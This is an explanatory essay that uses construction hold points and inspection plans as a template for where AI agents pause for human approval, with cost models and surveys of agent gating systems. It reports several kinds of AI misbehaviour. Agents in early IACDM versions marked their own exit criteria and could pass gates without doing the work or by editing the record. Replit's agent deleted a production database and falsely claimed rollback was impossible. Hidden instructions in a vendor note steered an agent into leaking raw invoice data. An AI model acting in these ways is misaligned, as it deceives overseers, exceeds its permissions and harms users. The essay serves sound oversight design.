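# Construction hold points as a template for staging AI agent autonomy

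## What hold points are and how an AI agent works

A hold point is a step beyond which work may not proceed until a named authority releases it. Builders, road agencies and nuclear regulators use hold points mostly where the next operation will hide the previous one or make it expensive to undo. They list hold points in an inspection and test plan (ITP), a table that shows what is checked at each step, the acceptance criterion, who does the check and what record they keep. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. The people who run agents have to make a similar decision about where an agent stops and waits.

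### One concrete pour

To make the footing under a bridge pier, carpenters build the formwork, which is the mould for the wet concrete, and steel fixers tie a cage of reinforcing bars (rebar) inside it. Concrete resists squeezing well but stretching poorly, so the footing depends on the bars wherever a load bends it. An inspector measures the cage against the drawings and signs for it. Workers then pour the concrete, which covers the bars for the life of the bridge, so anyone who wants to check them later has to scan through the concrete or break it out.

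The hold point for rebar comes just before the concrete is poured. In SunCam's *Building Rebar Inspection*, an engineer inspecting the steel for a new school building says the crew "cannot pour concrete until I have approved the rebar in writing". *Hold Points*, from the Missouri Department of Transportation (MoDOT), has thirty entries for road and bridge jobs. Two of them stop a pour so that someone can inspect forms, dimensions and rebar, and several more stop work before concrete goes into bridge decks, retaining walls or sign foundations. Inspectors using a checklist from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) note bar size, spacing and clearance as planned and as built, check that spliced bars overlap by at least 30 bar diameters, and record whether anyone approved the forms and steel before the concrete arrived.

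An ITP for the footing might contain the four rows below. The rebar checks follow the Missouri and federal lists, and the other entries are typical.

| Step | What someone checks | Acceptance criterion | Who checks | Record | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Steel certificates, concrete mix design | Grades match the specification | Client's engineer, at a desk | Marked-up certificates | Review point |
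| Fixing the bars | Workmanship in progress | Drawings | Client's inspector, unannounced | Diary note | Surveillance |
| Cage complete, before the pour | Form dimensions; bar size, spacing, clearance, overlap | Drawings; overlaps of 30 bar diameters or more | Client's engineer | Signed release | Hold point |
| During the pour | Sampling of fresh concrete for strength tests | Sampling method in the specification | Contractor's technician; the client may attend | Test sheet | Witness point |

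At the hold point, the crew may not pour until the releasing authority, here the client's engineer, gives a release. A release is the recorded decision that lets the work proceed. At a witness point, the contractor notifies a party who may come and inspect, but the work may continue if that party doesn't respond within the agreed period. At a review point, someone checks documents or test records rather than the physical work. Surveillance is unscheduled or sampled observation that does not stop the work.

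Real projects use the term in much the same way. The Australian Rail Track Corporation (ARTC), in *Inspection and Test Plans* (2016), defines a hold point as one "beyond which work may not proceed without the authorisation of a designated authority". The builder Hutchies uses nearly the same words in *Hold and Witness Points*, and says hold points are there to protect workers, the public and the environment, and to confirm that work meets the specified quality before anyone builds on top of it. At ARTC, whoever writes the plan marks a selected inspection as "surveillance" by default if it is neither a hold point nor a witness point.

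"Review point" is the loosest of the terms. The software vendor HoldPoint codes each line of a concrete ITP as H, W or R, where R means review. South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *PC-QA1B Quality Management Requirements* (2025), a specification for the state's major projects, has no review category. It applies hold and witness points to paperwork as well as physical work, and labels each one "documentation" or "construction quality". A document can therefore stop a job in South Australia, just as a badly tied reinforcement cage can. This matters for agents because the first thing an agent produces is often a plan.

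The same specification requires an ITP to list the activity, the test method, the frequency, the acceptance criteria and any time limits on a release. The plan must also state separately who is responsible for inspecting the work and who is responsible for accepting it. The contractor may not make up the acceptance criteria, which must replicate those in the contract. The plan must also reproduce the relevant contract clauses, so that the person who signs can see exactly what the signature covers. All of this is written before work starts, so when the inspector arrives at the footing, the only question left should be whether the steel matches the drawing.

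### Where the practice comes from

Much of it comes from general quality management. ISO 9001 is the international standard for how an organisation plans, checks and records its work, and a companion guideline, ISO 10005, covers writing a quality plan for a specific project or product. Clients turn these into contract terms. South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport requires contractors to comply with the Australian and New Zealand edition of ISO 9001 and adds its own rules on ITPs, hold points and witness points. The standard has just changed. Brunato's *ISO 9001:2026 to be Published on September 16, 2026* reported ISO's announced date for the new edition, and ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes it as an update that keeps the core framework of the 2015 text.

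Nuclear regulation has a stricter version. Appendix B to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (2021), first issued by the federal government on June 27, 1970, sets eighteen quality assurance criteria for US nuclear plants. They cover every activity that affects a safety-related function. Criterion X, on inspection, describes mandatory hold points as those "beyond which work shall not proceed without the consent of its designated representative", where "its" refers to the licence applicant. The applicant must indicate the specific hold points in appropriate documents.

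Criterion X applies only when a project needs mandatory hold points. The project must then identify them in the documents that govern the job, so that a welder or a concrete crew can find them. The criterion does not require projects to have hold points or specify where to put them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar rule for the storage of spent fuel. The wording on the NRC's page for that rule is almost the same, except that work "should not proceed" where the reactor rule has "shall not".

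Two other provisions of Criterion X bear on agents. First, the inspector must be someone other than the person who did the work. Second, where inspecting the finished product is impossible or disadvantageous, the plant must monitor the methods, equipment and people used to produce it. If either inspection or monitoring would be inadequate alone, the plant must do both.

As part of a large package of licensing reforms, the NRC (2026) proposed on July 1 to let licensees choose an internationally aligned quality assurance framework instead of Appendix B.

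### How an agent runs a task

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Some of that text follows a fixed format, which the software around the model reads as a tool call, a request for one action such as running a command, opening a page or changing a file. The software performs the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the software stops it.

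Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build these systems, call the surrounding software the harness. One of their examples is an agent whose user wants a new feature in a large body of code. Its run might go as follows:

1. The user gives the goal: add the feature, run the tests, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code.
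2. The agent writes a plan that names the files it expects to change.
3. It makes a first tool call, a search of the code, and the harness returns the matches.
4. It edits a file and calls the test program. Two tests fail.
5. It reads the failures, edits again, reruns the tests, and opens the pull request once they pass.

Nobody knew in advance how many times the fourth and fifth steps would repeat. An agent can repeat this loop indefinitely, so production harnesses cap the number of steps, the cost of each step and the running time, as Zhou and colleagues describe.

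The model cannot run a command itself, so it sends a tool call to the harness, which can hold the call before carrying it out. An approval gate is a rule that pauses a tool call or a plan until a person or another system approves it. Developers often build these gates from hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set events, such as just before a tool call or a file write.

Work with an agent has four natural places to pause. The earliest is before the run, when people can still debate the goal, tools and limits. *SDAD* (2026), a method for developing software with agents, puts a gate at the end of each phase, starting with a signed requirements document. Agents may draft the gate's checklist and look for gaps, while accountable humans or independent verification agents approve the move to the next phase.

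The second place is the plan, where *Waypoint* (2026) stops a coding agent and has it write the plan into a file that people and later agent runs can consult. The file lists the code and documents the agent inspected and the sources it could not reach. If the agent relies on a premise that the code does not support, it must either link the premise to a gate that will test it or state what follows if the premise is false. Where a command or test can settle a criterion, the plan gives the command and the expected result. Criteria that need human judgement, such as whether a page layout looks right, are explicitly marked, and the agent cannot close their gates while it executes the plan. A Waypoint plan thus has several of the columns of an ITP, including the criterion, the method and who judges. In South Australian terms, the pause is a documentation hold point.

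*SPOQ* (2026), a method for running several coding agents at once, also gates the plan, but does so with a score. The plan must average 95 out of 100 across ten metrics and score at least 90 on each. The developers observed in their own use of the method that plans below 90 on any metric needed rework more than half the time, compared with less than 10 percent of plans that scored above 95 overall. These figures measure wasted effort, so they don't show whether the gate catches dangerous plans.

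Third, the harness can pause at a single tool call. When it asks the user about that call, the gate is a permission prompt. Zhou and colleagues describe the modes in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as ranging from full autonomy to mandatory approval of every call. Most operators want something in between. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests a baseline in which agents read freely, need one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and face stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

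The last place to pause is the end of the run, when a person reviews what the agent has produced. SPOQ has its second gate here and scores the finished code on another ten metrics. A pause at the end works well for a pull request, which changes nothing until somebody merges it, but it comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

Zhou and colleagues sort the human checks into three patterns. The first, approval before an action, is effectively a hold point. The second, review after the action, resembles a review point, or surveillance if the reviewer only samples. In the third, escalation, the agent runs alone until the harness detects a risk signal, such as sensitive data or low confidence, and then it halts. An ITP has no row for escalation because its stops are set in advance. The closest equivalent on a building site is a non-conformance, which is work or a process that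 does not meet its requirement. In South Australia, once anyone identifies a non-conformance, the contractor may not repair it, cover it up or carry on with subsequent work until the client has released the report on it. None of the three patterns matches the witness point, where work may go on if no one responds.

### Who has made the comparison

No published agent system appears to be modelled on construction's ITPs or hold points. *V1 — Human-in-the-Loop*, a catalogue of agent design patterns, calls the blocking stop an approval gate, human checkpoint or mandatory review gate, but not a hold point. Its test for using one is still one a site engineer would recognise: stop where an error would do more harm than the delay. Addy Osmani's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* recommends human checkpoints at specification review, code review, test verification and deployment approval, which are customary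 checks for a software team. SDAD takes its phase gates from the textbook software life cycle.

*PACE-SIMS* (2026) comes closest. It describes an agent that supervises measurements by secondary ion mass spectrometry, which determines what a material contains by knocking atoms off its surface with an ion beam. A researcher approves a plan that names the checkpoints and the quality criteria. A separate control program runs the measurements and pauses at each checkpoint, where the agent examines the data and records one of four decisions: accept, correct a parameter, repeat the measurement once at a spare location, or "escalate and hold", which keeps everything paused until a human responds. All commands to the instrument, whether from people or the agent, go through one path, so the agent cannot bypass the pause.

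This is structured much like an ITP, with named stops, criteria fixed beforehand and a recorded decision at each stop. But here the agent does the inspecting. It can pass a checkpoint on its own judgement, and it stops when it runs out of permitted remedies. At the footing, work stops automatically and only the engineer can lift the hold.

The word "witness" means something different in *IACDM* (2026), a method for AI-assisted software development, than it does in construction. In the first versions of IACDM, the agent itself marked each exit criterion as met and the control program only checked for the mark, so an agent could pass a gate without doing the work. With a witness criterion, a separate process records that an event took place, such as the tests running and passing, in a field that the agent has no tool to write. Work on a building site can go ahead if the witness is absent, but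 work in IACDM can't continue until the witness has recorded the event. This makes the witness criterion a kind of hold point with a machine as the releasing authority. The gate blocked four projects whose tests had passed, because the software could not read the test output. An agent with access to the file system could also bypass the gate by editing the record directly.

A little more work goes in the other direction and applies software or AI to construction. *A Construction-Phase Digital Twin Framework for Quality Assurance and Decision Support* (2026) puts software at the hold points of a bridge. For a drilled shaft, the system gathers the inspection and material test records, checks them against the requirements, and either releases the shaft so that column work can begin or holds it for correction. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* examines how regulation treats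 AI tools that contractors buy. It finds that human oversight is the principal control, and warns that this control fails wherever oversight is specified "without being sized", that is, without working out how much the job needs. Neither work is about using the ITP to govern an agent.

So agent designers seem to have developed approval gates largely without reference to construction. They may still have borrowed the idea indirectly without citing it, since software engineering has long drawn on other kinds of engineering. The construction industry has dealt for decades with a problem that agent developers met recently, and it has documented its solutions in unusual detail. It remains unclear whether an ITP can settle where an agent pauses in a multi-step task, who lets it continue, and how the pauses are removed as the agent builds a track record.

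## Which steps should require a stop

MoDOT's list has thirty hold points, from the first soil disturbance to the final coat of paint on the steel. Most entries give the purpose of the inspection, but the department does not group them. The table below groups them by why work has to stop then rather than later. A few entries could go in two rows.

| Reason for the stop | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
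| The next operation will cover the work | 19 | Graded soil before base rock; pipes before backfill; rebar before a pour; steel between coats of paint |
| Later work depends on the result | 6 | Pile-driving records; bolt tests before girders go up; tests of a drilled shaft before the column |
| The public or the environment is at risk | 3 | Erosion controls before anyone disturbs the land; road signs before work starts or traffic patterns change |
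| Someone must measure a quantity for payment | 2 | Original ground before excavation; a pit that supplies fill, before and after use |

The payment entries have a lot in common with the rebar. Once an excavator has dug a hole, nobody can measure the original surface, so the state can't work out how much digging it owes the contractor for. So in 21 of the 30 cases, the inspector has a last chance to look at something.

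In the six dependency cases, the evidence usually survives, but mistakes become harder to correct. After a crew fills a drilled shaft with concrete, someone reviews the results of crosshole sonic logging, which finds flaws by sending ultrasound between tubes in the shaft. If a flaw came to light after the crew had built the column, fixing it would mean taking the column down too. If a road opens to traffic with a sign missing, even the first driver to pass could have a crash that no later repair can undo.

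The rule behind the list is roughly to stop immediately before a step that would hide an error, make it much more expensive to correct, or expose outsiders to it. For certain pipe culverts under a road, MoDOT wants the inspection after the crew finishes the aggregate base and before it lays the pavement. For culverts elsewhere, the inspector must wait at least 30 days after the grade is complete, presumably so that the soil can settle and any bending of the pipe can show. A stop can come too late, for instance when a second layer of steel already hides the first.

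The rule requires an agent to stop before it sends an email, publishes a page, makes a payment, grants someone access or deletes the only copy of a file. Searching code or drafting a document usually needs no stop. The payment entries also apply to agents. Before an agent rewrites a table of accounts, someone should record the number of rows and the totals, because the rewrite destroys the original figures needed to check it.

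### What a stop is worth

The placement rule finds candidate stops, but every stop costs money and some aren't worth it. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming set out a test for whether a factory should inspect incoming parts, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives the arithmetic. Suppose a share p of the parts is defective, inspecting one part costs k1, and repairing a finished product with a bad part in it costs k2. The factory should inspect every part if p is greater than k1/k2, and none if p is smaller.

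A television maker in Deming's book paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing every circuit saved money only if more than 1 percent were bad. The actual rate was 0.015 percent, but the company tested them all and wasted almost 30 cents on each, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store was better off checking them all.

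Checking half the parts is never the cheapest policy in these examples, because nobody can tell the parts apart beforehand. If checking one saves money on average, so does checking the next. But this depends on strong conditions. A bad part must always make the finished product fail its final test, a good part must never do so, and the defect rate must be stable. Even a factory that has stopped routine inspection has to sample enough parts to know whether the defect rate has changed.

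Papadakis, a specialist in manufacturing inspection, compared Deming's test with several factory cases and found that practice matched it. Full inspection saved money where the test called for it. Deming ultimately wanted firms to improve their processes until they no longer needed full inspection, but in several of these cases that didn't happen even over a long period.

Steps in a construction job or an agent's run are not interchangeable like circuits, so the test has to apply to each stop separately. It also has to allow for a check that misses things. Five quantities are enough:

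- p is the chance that the step contains an error.
- d is the chance that the check finds it.
- L is the cost if the error comes to light late.
- r is the cost of fixing it now.
- c is the cost of the inspection and the delay.

Without a stop, the expected cost is p × L. With a stop, the project pays c every time, pays r when the check finds an error, and still pays L when the check misses one, which comes to c + p × d × r + p × (1 − d) × L. The stop is the cheaper option when

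**p × d × (L − r) > c**

Deming's rule is the special case where the check finds every defect (d = 1) and L − r is the extra cost of repairing the finished product.

The dollar figures in the next table are illustrative. All four agent rows involve the same deletion, a command that might remove the wrong records.

| Step | p | d | L | r | c | p × d × (L − r) | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
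| Reinforcement before a pour | 5% | 80% | 400,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 15,800 | Yes |
| Agent deletes data, no backup | 2% | 70% | 50,000 | 50 | 20 | 699 | Yes |
| Same, with a day-old backup | 2% | 70% | 3,000 | 50 | 20 | 41 | Yes |
| Same, day-old backup and a weak check | 2% | 30% | 3,000 | 50 | 20 | 18 | No |
| Same, with a tested restore | 2% | 70% | 500 | 50 | 20 | 6 | No |

The reinforcement stop saves many times what it costs. It would still be worthwhile if only one cage in 150 had an error, or if the inspector caught little more than a tenth of the errors. This is almost entirely because L is so large, since breaking out a finished footing costs far more than retying some bars.

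In the deletion rows, a tested restore removes the case for a stop, even though the agent is no more reliable. A weak check can also remove it, as in the row with the day-old backup. But when the loss is very large, even a weak check is worthwhile. With no backup, the stop would break even with a reviewer who caught only 2 percent of the bad deletions. That stop would not make the deletions safe, because the reviewer would let the other 98 percent through.

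These quantities are hard to measure. According to the National Research Council's *Inspection and Other Strategies for Assuring Quality in Government Construction* (1991), practices varied so much between projects that there was no reliable information on what quality assurance costs in general construction. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is mostly damage to reputation, which is hard to quantify. The same is true of the loss when an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person. Still, a rough estimate of L is often enough, because L can be a hundred times larger for an unrecoverable step than for a recoverable one.

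### Buying undo instead of a stop

The deletion in the table has an expected cost of $1,000 without a backup. A stop that catches 70 percent of errors reduces the total to about $321, most of it from errors the reviewer misses. A tested restore reduces it to $10 plus the cost of maintaining the restore, so at these prices an operator should prefer the restore if maintaining it costs less than about $311 per deletion. Software teams often have this choice, but builders rarely do because taking a footing apart and putting it back is expensive.

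*AgentRewind* (2026) describes one such system. It restores the agent's working context and environment to an earlier checkpoint, then lets the agent continue with information from the failed attempt. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered. Rollback of effects on the outside world, such as a payment, was rarer still. The argument based on easy undo therefore applies mainly to files, code and databases under the operator's own control.

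Even there, a restore can go wrong and raise L again. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. A restore that worked when no one else was editing may therefore erase a colleague's work in production, so restores ought to be tested while other people are writing.

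### Repeated errors, false alarms and tired reviewers

Errors can also share a cause, although the discussion so far has treated them as independent. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions will often make the same mistake in every file it edits, just as a crew working from an outdated drawing will misplace the reinforcing bars in every footing. A single early check can then keep the mistake from being repeated in the rest of the work.

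Suppose an agent updates customer records in 200 batches, and a misunderstanding would cost $40 per batch to clean up, with p still at 2 percent, d at 70 percent and c at $20. If the batches failed independently, checking any one of them would save less than a dollar. If one misunderstanding spoils all of them, L for the whole job is $8,000, and a check after the first batch is worth about $111. If that check finds nothing, an error is less likely, so a second independent check is worth about $34 and a third only about $10, which is less than c. The agent should therefore stop twice and then run to the end.

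MoDOT requires a crew replacing a bridge deck to pause after removing roughly 250 square feet so that someone can inspect the girders and diaphragms for damage. The crew must pause again when the old deck is off, and the engineer can add more stops in between.

False rejections weaken the case for a stop. Wheeler (2021), in *Tightened 100-Percent Inspection*, points out that measurement error always causes some misclassification, even when a factory inspects everything. If f is the chance that a reviewer rejects correct work and w is the cost of that mistake, the condition becomes p × d × (L − r) > c + (1 − p) × f × w. Most steps are correct, so 1 − p is close to one and even a small f matters. In the day-old-backup row, a reviewer who wrongly refuses 8 percent of good deletions, at $300 each, adds about $24 to the cost of the stop. The total is then about $44 against a benefit of $41, so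 the stop is no longer worthwhile. An 8 percent refusal rate is realistic. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that 80 volunteers in an experiment refused between 8 and 14 percent of an agent's harmless requests, depending on the design of the prompt.

Evaluating each stop separately also misses its effect on later stops. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats human attention as a limited budget that every stop draws on. A pointless stop at ten in the morning takes two minutes and may also lower d for an important one at eleven. Turan's results on fatigue come from a model rather than from observing reviewers. If the model is roughly right, an operator would do better to rank the candidate stops by how much loss each prevents per minute of attention, and work down the list until the reviewers' time runs out, than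 to approve every stop that passes the test on its own.

### How agent designers place gates

Some designers stop the agent when it is unsure. Under *A2H* (2026), a protocol for how agents contact people, an agent asks for help if its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold, if someone has flagged the action in advance as irreversible, or if the agent gets stuck in a loop. Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule, with a cost limit in place of the loop condition. Confidence is at best an estimate of p. Under a rule based on confidence alone, a reviewer has to check doubtful searches that can do no harm, while a confident agent can delete a database without asking. MoDOT's list has no confidence test, so a contractor who feels sure about the rebar still has to wait.

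*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a simulation. Its method scores each tool call by the probability of failure times the consequence, then chooses whether to run it, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) or ask a person. Leaving aside the disruption of interrupting someone, a check is worthwhile when the share of errors it removes, times that score, exceeds the resources it uses. This is the stop-by-stop rule without r. Each method had the same computing budget for its checks, and a run counted as harmful if it had at least one serious failure in 20 steps.

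| How the gate chooses | Harmful runs | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 32.8% | 0% |
| Uncertainty alone | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Consequence alone | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Uncertainty × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.5% | 0% |

Ranking by consequence alone gave the fewest harmful runs, which is some support for the Missouri approach of fixing stops by the type of work. But it also took the most human time and completed the fewest error-free runs of any gate. CASEL achieved most of the reduction in harmful runs with far fewer approvals. The system in the last row, which could not match the check to how reversible the action was, did slightly worse than the gate that used uncertainty.

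The weak point is the value of d. Zhang and colleagues assumed that human approval removes 96 percent of failures, but the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved 55 percent of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24 percent with the best design. With real reviewers, the methods that rely most on approval would probably have a smaller advantage.

Sorting by reversibility and impact comes closest to construction practice. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that first blocks the actions on a forbidden list, then allows low-risk actions automatically, and sends the rest to a person. If the categories are too coarse, the gate blocks safe work. If they are too fine, somebody has to maintain a very long list. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes:

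| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved copy that the agent has authority to restore, before any outsider sees the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time |
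| R4, irreversible | Impossible, as when an outsider has read a secret | Never act without explicit authorisation |

They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. About 62 percent were R0 and 21 percent were R4, so under this policy most tools would need no stop.

The classes did not reduce interruptions, however. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, their gate paused 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. In recorded attacks, their gate stopped all 29 of the harmful actions they could identify, while the simple rule stopped 18. The gate caught the other 11 because it treated fetching a web page as a possible leak. This matters for the R0 row because a request that seems only to read something can send private data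 out.

Reversibility also leaves out severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. A company can refund a wrong charge, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. Huang and Zhou include impact as their second dimension for this reason. They also suggest limiting the damage directly with sandboxes, rate limits and spending caps. These limits lower L in the formula before anyone has to review anything.

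The same tool can be reversible in one situation and not in another, so attaching a class to each tool is not enough. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a reversibility ratio, which depends on its tools and is known before the run starts. That ratio would help a planner, but it would miss these differences. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored unsaved text in a rich editor. In Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, the documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases but lost information if the agent had been in the middle of a merge.

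People also disagree about the labels. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help and gave only 75 of them the same class as in their own draft registry. Most of the other ratings were stricter.

Commercial products combine several rules for when an agent must stop. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs and 16 let the user set limits on directories, networks or other resources. OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent, bases some of its stops on the site it is visiting. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the user confirms actions with real-world consequences, must actively watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and can't use it for some high-risk tasks. In Claude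 Code, a classifier can decide which tool calls go through.

Limits on tools and places become outdated as the work changes. Wang and colleagues found that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that only two of the 21 systems offered a way to narrow it again. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, which they trace to a sandbox that gave it write access to production during a development task. A limit at the boundary of the development system would have kept L small, whatever the agent did inside.

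Most of these rules apply to one call at a time, but some harm is visible only across several. The gate that Waghmare and Sufi replayed does take earlier calls into account. Once the agent has read data, the gate pauses any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. But an approved destination can still receive the wrong file. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer who sees only that call can't see the earlier copying, just as a building inspector can't see reinforcing bars once concrete covers them, and so has no reason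 to refuse.

Reviewing the plan avoids some of this, because the reviewer sees the whole sequence and hasn't yet sat through dozens of prompts. Wang and colleagues recommend settling ambiguities at that stage, while the user is still thinking about the task. But no plan would have mentioned the vendor's note, which the agent came across halfway through. Plan review also depends on having the right requirements. The National Research Council makes the same point about buildings, where inspection can't correct wrong requirements.

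An agent's operator could adopt the fixed stops of an ITP by approving a plan that marks the irreversible calls and setting the harness to pause at each one, however confident the agent is. At each pause, the reviewer would need to see where the material came from as well as where it is going. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the origin of each file and compares the combined effect of the steps with the user's original instructions. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown", which also blocks the action in the version they tested. For one agent, the monitor cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. It also missed about one in nine of the violating steps, and reviewers who rely on its warnings won't be alerted to those.

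## What happens at a hold, witness or review point

After deciding where an agent must stop, an operator must decide what the agent hands over, how long it waits and which answers the reviewer can give. South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport answers these questions for builders in section 7 of PC-QA1B, its 2025 quality specification. The section's rules for documents serve the same purpose as review points.

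### Reaching the point

Under PC-QA1B, a hold or witness point counts as reached only when the client has received all the evidence that the work complies. For a site inspection, the work must also be complete enough to inspect, and the contractor must have involved the designer as the project's plans require. The contractor must then do its own inspection and decide that the work complies before notifying anyone. If the evidence or the work is incomplete when the notice goes out, the contractor must give notice again.

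At the bridge footing, the contractor's own staff would measure the cage and send the results before the client's engineer visits. The notice also goes to anyone else the contract names. On some projects that includes a construction verifier, who recommends whether the client should release the work. Each week the contractor sends a schedule of the site inspections due in the next two weeks, so a notice should rarely surprise anyone.

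| | Site inspection | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Default period | One business day, plus travel time | Ten business days |
| When the period starts | When the client has all the information | When the client has all the information |
| Answers at a hold point | Release, or refuse with reasons and what may be needed | Release or comment; for design documents, also release with conditions |
| After a refusal or comments | Contractor notifies everyone again | Contractor resubmits and the period restarts |
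| No answer at a hold point | Work stays stopped | Work stays stopped |
| No answer at a witness point | Work may continue after the period | Work may continue after the period |

The contract can set a different period for a particular point, and for a document it can specify "as required", which means there is no time limit.

An agent can ask for approval as soon as it has composed a tool call, before anything has checked that call. Under the South Australian order, the agent would check first. Before asking to delete records, it could count how many match and compare the total with the number the task implies. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its cloud platform, includes a very small example of this. An expenses program rejects any claim of zero or less before it asks a person to approve the rest.

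A check like this reduces p, the chance that the step still contains an error when the reviewer sees it. In the earlier example of a deletion with a day-old backup, a human stop that cost $20 saved about $41. If the agent's own check removed half the errors, the stop would save about $21 and barely pay for itself. With no backup, the stop would still save about $350, so the operator should keep both the agent's check and the human stop.

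PC-QA1B requires inspection records to give the actual results, so a tick beside "bar spacing" isn't enough. For an agent, the equivalent is the test program's output, which the harness can capture directly, rather than the agent's statement that the tests passed. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on approvals for agent systems, gives an example of an agent's statement being wrong: in the Replit database deletion, the agent told its user that rollback was impossible, but a restore worked.

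An agent's check also can't reveal a misunderstanding that the check is based on. If the agent misunderstands which customers are "inactive", it will count the wrong records and find the number it expected. The acceptance criterion should therefore come from the person who set the task, as the criteria in an ITP come from the contract.

### What the reviewer sees and can answer

A client reviewing a contractor's document can ask for more data, for access to the contractor's records, and for a qualified person to explain it. People who approve an agent's actions usually get much less. Wang and colleagues compared approval systems along six dimensions. The table lists each dimension with the nearest South Australian practice.

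| Dimension | Examples in agent systems | South Australia |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command, a file change, a plan, or wider permissions | A document or a piece of physical work |
| How much one approval covers | One command, one tool call, a plan, or a whole session | The work or document at one named point |
| What triggers the pause | Every action, leaving a sandbox, a dangerous pattern, estimated risk, or low confidence | A point the contract names in advance |
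| Possible answers | Yes or no; yes and remember; approve, edit or reject; approve with feedback | Release, or refuse with reasons; comments on documents |
| How the system limits interruptions | "Always allow", automatic approval inside a sandbox, or approval of the plan alone | Witness points, which the client may skip |
| What the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a comparison of old and new text, or a plan | All the evidence of compliance |

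Wang and colleagues found that users see the most information in the less common kinds of approval. Devin, a coding agent, shows its user a plan and later the proposed code changes. More often, the user is asked to approve a single command and sees only its text, which a technical user may be able to judge but most other people can't. Some products by default request permission for an action without giving any context.

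AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality when the reviewer sees only the proposed action. It recommends storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences where the reviewer can open them, with the main factors at the top. This is close to the package a contractor sends before an inspection, except that the contractor's package includes measurements that show whether the work is right. A reviewer needs that evidence more than the agent's explanation of why it proposed the action.

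Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, offers developers two kinds of pause. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains both with an assistant that books staff holidays. In the first, user confirmation, the service pauses before running a function the developer has marked and passes the function's name and values to the application, which shows them to the user. The user can only answer yes or no. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, the function runs if the user chooses CONFIRM and doesn't run if the user chooses DENY.

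The other kind, return of control, lets the user edit the request. The agent prepares it, and the application displays it as a form and carries it out after the user submits it. An employee who sees that the holiday starts on a Sunday can correct the date before submitting.

Editing is risky, though, because it happens after the agent has done its check. In AWS's example, an employee with five days of leave asks for three, and the agent confirms that the balance is sufficient. If the employee then changes the three to 100, only the application's own validation can stop the new request.

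South Australia avoids this problem because the client doesn't alter the work. An inspector who finds a bar out of place explains what is wrong. The contractor corrects it, inspects the cage again and sends a new notice. An agent system that lets reviewers edit should likewise rerun its checks on the edited values.

### When nobody answers

At a hold point, the client must respond. If the site inspection has no verifier, the client must attend at the notified time and either release the work or explain why it can't. If a verifier takes part, the client has one business day after the verifier's recommendation to respond. If the client misses the deadline, the contractor still has to wait, because section 7 has no provision for proceeding without a release.

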